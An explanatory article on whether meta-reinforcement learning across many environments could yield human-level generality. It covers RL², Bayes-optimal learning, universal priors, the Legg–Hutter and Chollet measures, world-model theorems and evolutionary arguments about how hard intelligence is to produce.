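# Can meta-reinforcement learning across many environments reach human-level generality, or are ideas missing?

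## What is meta-reinforcement learning, and what would human-level generality mean?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent practises on many different tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. It builds on reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a program that is good at one thing, such as a single board game, while meta-RL aims for a program that can work out a decent strategy for an unfamiliar game within a few attempts. Researchers disagree about whether meta-RL, given enough tasks and computing power, could produce an agent that picks up new skills as broadly and quickly as a person, or whether that would require new ideas.

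### Environments, policies and task distributions

An environment is a world, simulated or real, that an agent observes, acts in and receives rewards from. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In nearly all recent work, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one run through an environment, from a starting state to an end. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of an episode as the sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward that arrives $t$ steps in is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the expected return.

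Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best reinforcement learning agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, while the human player in the same comparison needed about two hours. They attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior. Without one, an agent has to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch for every game.

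In meta-RL, researchers try to train the prior itself. Instead of using one environment, the training program draws from a task distribution, which is a collection of environments and goals with a probability for each. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen, where the pots could be in any cupboard. Training it from scratch in that kitchen would take too long and might damage the kitchen. Practice in many other kitchens could teach it how to get to know a new one, by opening the cupboards and remembering where the spices were. Meta-RL therefore has two levels of learning. The outer loop is the slow training that changes the network's weights across tasks, and it produces the inner loop, which is the fast learning within a single task.

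### The RL² procedure

Two groups published almost the same design in November 2016. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, named theirs RL², because it uses slow reinforcement learning to produce fast reinforcement learning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, working mostly at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-RL. Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next as a kind of working memory. In Duan and colleagues' terms the procedure runs like this:

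1. Draw a task from the distribution and start with a blank hidden state.
2. Let the agent play an episode. At each step the network receives the current observation together with its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. When the episode ends, start another in the same environment and leave the hidden state alone. All the episodes on one task together make up a trial.
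4. Add up the reward over the whole trial, and use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that such totals rise.
5. Wipe the hidden state, draw another task, and go round again.

(Wang and colleagues use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial, which is a trap for anyone who reads the two papers together.)

The extra inputs in the second step matter. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance on their test problems dropped to chance.

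Beck and colleagues write the quantity that the outer loop maximises as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M, \theta)}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p(M)$ for the task distribution and $M$ for one task drawn from it. $\tau$ is the record of everything that happens in a trial when a network with weights $\theta$ is run on task $M$. A trial has $H$ episodes of $T$ steps each, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks, and the inner one averages over possible trials on each task. The objective is to find the weights that give the network the most reward over a whole trial, averaged over tasks.

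The formula has no term for learning or curiosity, but both raise the total because it sums reward across episodes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares two imaginary agents. One quickly finds a way to get 0.9 points per step and keeps doing so. The other explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 points per step, and then gets 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640 and leads from then on. An outer loop that scored agents over 100 steps would therefore discourage this kind of exploration, while one that scored them over several thousand steps would encourage it, provided the discount is mild.

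Duan and colleagues saw the effect in small simulated mazes. The agent gained a point for reaching a target, lost 0.04 points for every step, and had two episodes in each maze, with the walls and the target in the same place both times. On 1,000 test mazes, the agent from the best of several training runs averaged 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and had to search again. When the researchers let it continue for a third, fourth and fifth episode in the small mazes, its average rose slightly, to between 42 and 44 steps. It presumably gained nothing from the later episodes because it had trained only on trials of two episodes.

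### Learning without changing the weights

After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on new tasks, so any improvement within a task had to take place in the hidden state. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the trained network as a free-standing learning algorithm that learns just by taking in another piece of data. This is now usually called in-context learning, which means improving at a task from experience held in the network's memory or input, with no change to its weights. The term comes from language models, where the text in the model's input serves the same purpose as the hidden state in RL².

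These learned algorithms can perform well. Both groups tested their networks on bandit problems, in which the agent faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a fixed number of pulls between finding the best machine and using it. In some versions of the problem, a method called the Gittins index gives the best possible strategy. On two machines and 100 pulls, Wang and colleagues' network beat two standard hand-designed algorithms but did somewhat worse than the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues' network roughly matched the index in most settings but fell short in the hardest, with 50 machines and 500 pulls, where it averaged 438.9 points to the index's 463.7.

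Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's score. So the network could represent the better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it. They concluded that the outer loop needed better reinforcement learning techniques. Those could be new ideas or gradual improvements to old ones, and the same question comes up below at a much larger scale.

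### How it differs from multi-task training and fine-tuning

In plain multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent also trains on many tasks, but it is given a description of the one it is facing. Beck and colleagues regard this as the easier problem, since the agent doesn't have to find out which task it has. But if the description is only an arbitrary label, a label that never occurred in training carries no information, and the agent has no other way to identify the task. A meta-RL agent can still try actions and observe the results.

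Fine-tuning means further adjusting a trained network's weights on a new task. The earlier training isn't designed to prepare the network for fine-tuning, so a robot's network trained in one kitchen may be a poor starting point for the next. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) combines fine-tuning with meta-learning. Its inner loop changes the weights by ordinary gradient steps, and its outer loop looks for the starting weights from which those steps help most.

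The main weakness of RL² is that it may do badly on out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks different in kind from those in training. Its inner loop is faster than MAML's, but its way of learning comes from the training tasks. MAML's inner loop is a general-purpose procedure, so under certain conditions it can learn any kind of task, including one unlike the training tasks. Beck and colleagues see this as a general tradeoff in meta-learning, which makes learning faster at test time but needs more training data and loses some generality. That loss is a problem for anyone hoping to reach generality through meta-learning. The obvious remedy is a task distribution so broad that very little lies outside it, and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is a prominent attempt at this. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the line of work from the first meta-learners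 to that agent. They also note that today's large general-purpose models increasingly adapt in ways that once required special training, and argue that without exact definitions it is hard to say whether this is genuine meta-learning.

### Measuring generality

The most ambitious formal definition of general intelligence is Legg and Hutter's. They started from informal definitions by experts, took the common core to be an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

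$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is $\pi$ and its universal intelligence is $\Upsilon(\pi)$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess has little weight and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments.

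Like the RL² objective, the Legg–Hutter measure averages an agent's total reward over a distribution of environments. It is roughly the meta-RL objective with a distribution that includes every computable environment.

The measure has well-known problems. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the measure's breadth but rejects the principle behind its weights, Occam's razor, which tells a reasoner to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Another problem, specific to the question of human-level learning, is that the sum counts only reward, so it does not separate what an agent learned from what it knew at the start. Its weights also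 depend on program length, which has no particular connection with the things people need to learn.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) builds a definition of intelligence around these two points. Chollet argues that a developer can produce skill at a known task either by writing knowledge into the system or by supplying unlimited training data. A lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could play any video game well if it stored enough situations, but it would barely generalise. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

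So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from the practice. As a formula, with some subscripts left out:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

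The scope is the set of tasks $T$ that interest the tester. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. $C$ is one possible course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the behaviour needed in the test differs more from the simplest behaviour that would have done well during practice. The denominator contains the system's priors, $P_T$, and its experience, $E_{T,C}$, each counted as relevant information about the solution. These terms rest on the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate $I$ exactly either. The formula is useful instead as a list of things to hold equal when comparing two learners.

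Chollet openly disagrees with Legg and Hutter and bases the scope of general intelligence on people. Human intelligence is itself specialised. People easily find near-optimal short routes through a small map, but they do worse than one of the crudest rules of thumb at finding the longest route, and they are effectively unable to navigate in four dimensions. "General" therefore means general over some range of tasks, and people can presently assess only the range that matters to them. On this approach, human-level generality is the ability to learn any task that a person can learn, from a comparable amount of experience. Meta-RL is meant to produce the same ability, so Chollet's kind of measure suits it better than Legg and Hutter's.

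Applying Chollet's scheme to a meta-trained agent takes some care, because the agent has already had an enormous amount of outer-loop training when it reaches a new task. Chollet counts that training as priors, and only to the extent that it is relevant to the task. A fair test must equalize prior knowledge about the world across the agents being compared, but prior knowledge of how to learn is part of the intelligence being tested. Chollet admits that the border between the two is partly a matter of judgement, and the outer loop of RL² stores both in the same weights.

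*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that tests based on this definition, such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. This objection is stronger against the tests than against the definition, which would apply just as well to learning a trade. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't address whether a system sets its own goals, which is a real gap.

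### The scale view and the missing-ideas view

The scale view is that known methods would reach human-level generality with more environments and more computation. The missing-ideas view is that no amount of scaling would get them there without at least one further conceptual advance. Neither view implies a date or a cost, so someone who holds the scale view could still think the computation is unaffordable, and someone who holds the missing-ideas view could expect the missing idea next year.

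*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes the scale view as the AI laboratories' main research bet. The laboratories use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on tasks whose outcome a program can check. They hope that training on millions of these tasks, across thousands of varied environments, will produce a general ability to solve problems. Supporters of the bet concede that during training the models need something like a million times as much experience as people to reach a given skill. They reply that a laboratory has to train a model only once, and that what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session. RL² involves the same trade-off, since its slow outer loop produces a fast inner one. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that the bet will be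 enough. Many skills allow only scarce and unrepeatable practice, and what a model learns in a session is lost unless it gets back into the weights.

Prominent researchers share the doubt, though about different things. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, has raised more than $1 billion for a company that wants agents to learn from their own experience without imitating human data. He is betting against language models as a starting point, but his position on reinforcement learning itself looks closer to the scale view. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing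 at roughly 50%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new idea. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* traces the main way of training language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning applied to them afterwards to methods from 1992. By that standard, hardly anything in modern AI was new, and the next breakthrough will probably be an old idea too. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a looser standard and lists landmarks in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. If discoveries of that size count, "one more idea" could be a few years away. Whether RL² counts as a new idea also depends on the standard, because Duan and colleagues combined an existing network with an existing training algorithm and traced their framing of the problem to control theory from 1960.

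The essay on learning on the job discusses on-policy self-distillation, an existing technique that trains a model's weights to predict what the same model would predict with a whole session in its memory. If a scaled-up version gave models lasting learning, supporters of scale would call it a known method with more computation, and their opponents would call it the missing idea. To avoid arguing over a definition, the two sides need to agree beforehand on which methods count as known. A reasonable rule is to count a method as known if it had worked in a published experiment, at any size, by the end of 2026.

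## Why would training on many environments produce a general learner?

The theoretical case for meta-RL rests on a link with Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, called a prior, and updates these probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that an agent with a memory, if trained to the optimum, acts like a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the task distribution, even though nobody programmed the rule into it. If they are right, a broad enough task distribution would produce a broadly capable learner, provided that someone could build the distribution and train a network to the optimum on it.

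### Why the optimum is Bayesian

Prediction is the easiest case. Suppose a training program picks a coin with a random bias, tosses it repeatedly, and has a network predict the probability of heads before each toss, without access to the bias. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Among sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, the average penalty is lowest when the network's prediction equals the fraction that continue with heads. This fraction is also the Bayesian answer, because coins that often land heads produce more sequences with that beginning and so are over-represented by exactly the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes. When all biases are equally probable, the right answer after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, which is 3/5 here.

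In general, the best prediction of the next observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones $x_{<t}$ is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

where $M$ is a task. The prediction that would be right for each task counts in proportion to that task's posterior, which is its probability given the evidence so far. For most interesting task distributions nobody can compute this sum directly. A well-trained network approximates the result without doing the sum, and its memory only has to keep what matters about the past, such as the counts of heads and tails.

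An agent that acts is a harder case, because its choices affect what it observes, and training has to improve the policy while collecting the data. But the RL² objective also averages reward over tasks that the agent can't identify in advance. The policy that maximises this average over the task distribution is called Bayes-optimal. It therefore makes the best use of the evidence it has, and gathers more when doing so is expected to increase its total reward.

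A bandit with two slot machines and two pulls is small enough to work out by hand. Each machine has a fixed probability of paying 1 point and otherwise pays nothing. The training program draws the two probabilities independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent that pulls the same machine twice earns half a point per pull on average, or 1 point in total.

An agent that learns can do better. Its first pull also earns 1/2 on average. If that pull pays, the machine's expected payout rises to 2/3, by the formula for coins, and the agent should stay. If it doesn't, the expected payout falls to 1/3, and the agent should switch to the untried machine, which is still at 1/2. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the expected total is

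$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{13}{12}$$

The gain is only 1/12 of a point, but over many pairs of machines it is enough for training to favour weights that make the agent stay after a win and switch after a loss. An agent that knew both probabilities from the start would average 4/3 points, so learning from a single pull achieves a quarter of the gain that full knowledge would bring.

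### Tests on problems with a known optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 small problems for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. Ten were prediction problems and four were two-machine bandits. One of the bandits had 20 pulls and the same uniform priors as the example above. They trained ten recurrent networks on each problem. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

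The researchers also fitted a translation between a network's hidden states and the running counts that a Bayesian program would keep. Translating from the network to the counts preserved the outputs well, but translating back worked less well, probably because the networks store more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave a network in different states. The match between the states themselves is weak evidence, since it was often about as good in untrained networks.

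Later experiments used harder sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which networks had to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias changed at hidden moments. Over 256 tosses, their total error was within about 0.01 nats (a standard unit of prediction error) of the exact Bayesian method's. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, and so did the exact method designed for the first pattern. This is good evidence that the networks' prior comes from the training distribution.

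However, problems with a known optimum are usually easy. Duan and colleagues' outer loop had already fallen short on their hardest bandit problem. Large language models can't be compared against an exact solution, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues cite Falck and others, who found that leading models violated a condition that exact Bayesian prediction must satisfy.

### When the prior is too narrow

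Bayes-optimality guarantees good performance only on average over the task distribution used in training. Suppose the outer loop trains an agent only on pairs of slot machines in which one pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the agent pulls one and gets nothing, it should be 90% sure that the other is better, because the bad machine fails nine times as often as the good one. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, one failure should make the agent only 60% sure, but the trained agent will still act as if it were 90% sure.

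With two machines, the error does no harm, since the agent should switch in either case. It does harm when the right choice depends on the degree of confidence. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.55 points in place of its last pull. It calculates that switching is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it turns the offer down. Switching is actually worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is less than the offer.

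More evidence wouldn't correct the agent either. Its prior gives zero probability to a machine with a 0.6 chance of paying, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. A person who saw a machine pay 12 times in 20 would start to doubt that its chance of paying was either 0.9 or 0.1, while an ideal agent with this training would keep choosing between those two values.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were, whereas people tend to be wary when they notice that they lack knowledge. It also reports modified training methods that made agents sensitive to this kind of ignorance in simple decision experiments. Such caution limits the damage from a narrow prior, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

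The broadest possible prior, which treats all possibilities alike, is useless for learning. If every string of ten 0s and 1s is equally probable, the tenth digit is 0 in half of the cases whatever the first nine are, so no predictor can beat guessing. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show more generally that, averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, every learner does equally well on what it hasn't yet seen, so learning is possible only if some worlds are more probable than others.

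Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people would continue it with 5, but the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ produces the same four numbers and then 29. Both rules fit the four numbers, so the preference for 5 has to come from a prior that favours simple rules.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to people too, so they don't rule out human-level generality through meta-RL. But they do imply that a learner's generality always depends on which tasks we choose and how we weight them.

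### Universal priors

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that rules out as little as possible and still allows learning. It assumes only that some computer program produces the observations, and it favours short programs. The prior probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Solomonoff induction predicts by applying Bayes' rule to this prior. If the true source is any computable probability distribution $\mu$, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$. Because this total is finite, the predictions must become almost perfect. For a deterministic source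 whose shortest program is $N$ bits long, the method makes fewer than $N$ mistakes (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Universal Predictors*).

AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is the corresponding ideal agent. It weights every computable environment essentially as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does, and plans for the highest expected reward. An RL² agent trained to the optimum on a task distribution with those weights would therefore act much like AIXI. No program can compute either ideal exactly, because it would have to run every possible program, including those that never stop.

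Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated training data by running random programs on a simple universal computer, with limits on program length, running time and output length, and proved that the distribution of the data approaches Solomonoff's prior as the limits rise. They also proved that the sampling can favour some programs over others without losing universality, under mild conditions such as giving every program a nonzero probability. This helps in practice because most random programs produce dull output, and a better sampling method gave 137 times as many interesting ones.

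Larger networks did better on these data. Large Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also applied some of what they learned to other problems, such as modular arithmetic and reversing a string. But the argument that a network would converge on Solomonoff induction assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

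Researchers disagree about whether language models are already on this path. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG. They take this as a sign that it finds general patterns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a compressor can favour statistically simple strings without weighting programs by their length. The objection seems right. The compression results show that learning from text transfers impressively to very different data, but they don't show that the model has learned a universal prior.

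Even a true universal prior wouldn't guarantee human-level learning. The bound on errors grows with the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and for a working kitchen that program would be very long. People get used to a new kitchen quickly because they already expect cupboards, taps and gravity. To learn as well from as little experience, an agent needs a prior weighted towards the kinds of task people face.

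Prediction is also not enough for an agent. Suppose a network learns from records of experts who know which of two doors hides a prize and always open the right one. When the network acts for itself, it opens a door at random and then treats its own choice as evidence that the prize is there, because in the records the prize was always behind the opened door. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. An agent can avoid them by training on the results of its own actions, which is a theoretical reason to use environments as well as text.

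### Finite tasks, finite memory and imperfect training

A training program can only use finitely many tasks, and an agent that is optimal on those may do badly on others from the same distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the map is the better choice during training. In new zoos it will sometimes misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better.

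They found the same failure in a guessing game. The agent saw a picture of an item of clothing and had to keep guessing what it was until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to give its best guess. When that guess was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it at every step. A version that moved on to the next most probable guess did better on new pictures, although the two had done equally well in training.

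Limited training leaves the robot uncertain about which world it is in. The map shows where the otters are, but many different worlds are consistent with the robot's training, so it can't be sure it is reading the map correctly. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the agent can't see everything relevant. The best policy generally needs a memory, because a failed attempt is evidence about which world the robot is in. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal in one of the possible worlds, or even in many of them, can still do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for the whole set.

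If RL² trains an agent on 200 game levels, the prior it learns covers only those levels. An agent that can recognise each level at a glance can recall the solution, so the outer loop never rewards it for experimenting. Memory makes adaptation possible, but an agent learns to adapt only if its training tasks leave it uncertain for a while about which task it faces.

Adding tasks reduces the problem, and a later section reports by how much. Better algorithms also help. Ghosh and colleagues tested one on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained four policies on overlapping samples drawn from 200 training levels and penalised the policies for disagreeing. On new levels, this method beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth.

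Memory is another limit. After up to 20 coin tosses there are about 2.1 million possible histories, but a network only has to distinguish the 231 possible pairs of counts of heads and tails. Other tasks may not allow this shortcut, and in the worst case the number of situations to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the trial. Networks can also fail on trials longer than those in training. In one experiment on sequences with a more complex structure, Transformers and recurrent networks matched the exact Bayesian method over 256 steps. Over 1,024 steps, the exact method still worked, but the recurrent networks got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly.

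The outer loop may also stop short of the optimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this can increase a predictor's error. If training leaves a network with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per sequence, averaged over all tasks, its average squared error rises by less than 0.01, but the extra error in a single environment with prior weight $w$ can be on the order of $0.01/w$. For an environment that makes up a millionth of the training distribution, that is about 10,000, whereas the ideal predictor's total error would be on the order of 20 at most. The extra error can be this large because bad predictions in situations that almost never occur in training barely affect the network's average score, and those situations may be normal in some rare environment.

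These figures describe a worst case, which trainers can improve on. Li and Teng also proved that if a share $\lambda$ of training goes to a particular family of tasks, however rare it was before, the average extra error on that family is at most on the order of $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the excess loss. So trainers can make a network reliable on the kinds of task they think to include, but a learner as general as a person would also have to handle kinds that nobody thought of.

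### What a general agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started with an agent that is already general and proved that its policy must contain a world model. By this they mean an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The term is also used for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

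The agent in the theorem can pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to carry out a repair in ten steps or else find an engineer. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then work out $P$ with an error of at most

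$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event that happens half the time and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of 51 steps and 0.03 with goals of 501 steps.

In the proof, the agent must choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a push sometimes opens a jammed door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or for it to open more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more probable outcome, so repeating the choice with thresholds other than 30 narrows down the probability that a push opens the door.

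One candidate for a missing idea is an explicit world model, which some researchers, including LeCun, propose building agents around. The theorem implies that any training method that produces a general agent of this kind also produces a world model, even if nobody designed one. So an agent without a separate world model doesn't necessarily lack something essential. But ordinary training may be an inefficient way to learn a world model, and Richens and colleagues see the result as a reason to build world models explicitly.

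The theorem makes strict assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent must see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions, covering agents that see only part of their environment. In the original paper's experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, since they can be optimal without any world model.

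A bigger restriction for meta-RL is that the theorem covers only new goals in a single environment. Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge, particularly of what causes what. In a building where the lights and the heating always come on together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know once somebody rewires the building.

### Which claim the theory supports

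In theory, a network with enough memory will learn the tasks people face as efficiently as any learner with the same prior could, if training reaches the optimum on a distribution that gives those tasks real weight. None of these results shows that meta-RL lacks an ingredient in principle. Even continual learning might become a meta-learning problem if agents were trained to recover old skills quickly, as Ortega and colleagues suggest, though they say it is unclear how to do this in practice.

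Besides the conditional claim, the scale view requires that people can build a suitable distribution of environments, and that known training methods can get close enough to the optimum at an affordable cost. No theorem settles either point. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has described part of the uncertainty as whether the path is easy, meaning that many sets of environments would lead to general intelligence, or hard, meaning that very few would.

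## What does human evolution show, and how much computation might be needed?

Human evolution is some evidence that a process similar to meta-RL has worked once. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection changed our ancestors' genomes according to how many descendants they left. This produced an animal that can learn algebra or sailing within one lifetime. On this account, evolution was the outer loop, and learning within a human lifetime is the inner loop.

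Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The stronger version is that engineers with enough computing power will be able to rerun evolution, putting artificial creatures through as much selection as our ancestors underwent, and get a similar result. This supports the scale view directly, since it needs no further idea. The weaker version is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so the problem can't be extraordinarily hard, and engineers, who can plan ahead, will probably solve it somehow. Someone who thinks an idea is missing can accept the weaker version and expect engineers to find the idea.

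Neither version shows that RL² in particular will work. A brain learns largely by changing the connections between its neurons, and those changes can last for decades. In this respect, learning during a human lifetime is closer to MAML's inner loop, which updates the weights, than to RL²'s, which keeps them fixed. Human evolution shows at most that an outer loop can find a general learner whose connections keep changing.

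### Could it have been luck?

Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in $10^{1000}$ does. In both, any civilisation that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it did so on its own planet, so the fact that we evolved may tell us very little about how likely that was.

How little human evolution tells us depends on an unsettled dispute about reasoning from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A person wakes up and learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all actual observers. Everyone is in those ten rooms under heads, but only 1% of people are under tails, so heads is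 now 100 times as probable as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. There are 100 times as many people under tails, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more people in our position. Even if the biological evidence favoured a universe where the chance of intelligence evolving is one in $10^{1000}$ by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. The assumption is hard to trust because it settles a biological question almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution, so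 the evidence has to come from features of evolution that observers weren't bound to find.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines went on to develop memory, complex learning and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed these abilities separately. We would exist whether or not octopuses had developed them, so the fact that they did is evidence that these abilities are fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. It isn't evidence about how easily the nervous system itself evolves, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. It also doesn't show how easily human intelligence evolves from intelligence like a crow's, since no other living species has reached the human level.

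The timing of evolution bears on that last distance. Suppose the route to intelligence included $n$ steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time $t$ is then proportional to $t^n$. Among the planets that succeed within their habitable period $T$, the fraction that finish by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

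Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If human intelligence required seven very improbable evolutionary steps, only about one in five of the planets that produced it would have done so this early, and the fraction falls further with more steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably few such steps, and that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so a long run of flukes between ape and human is unlikely.

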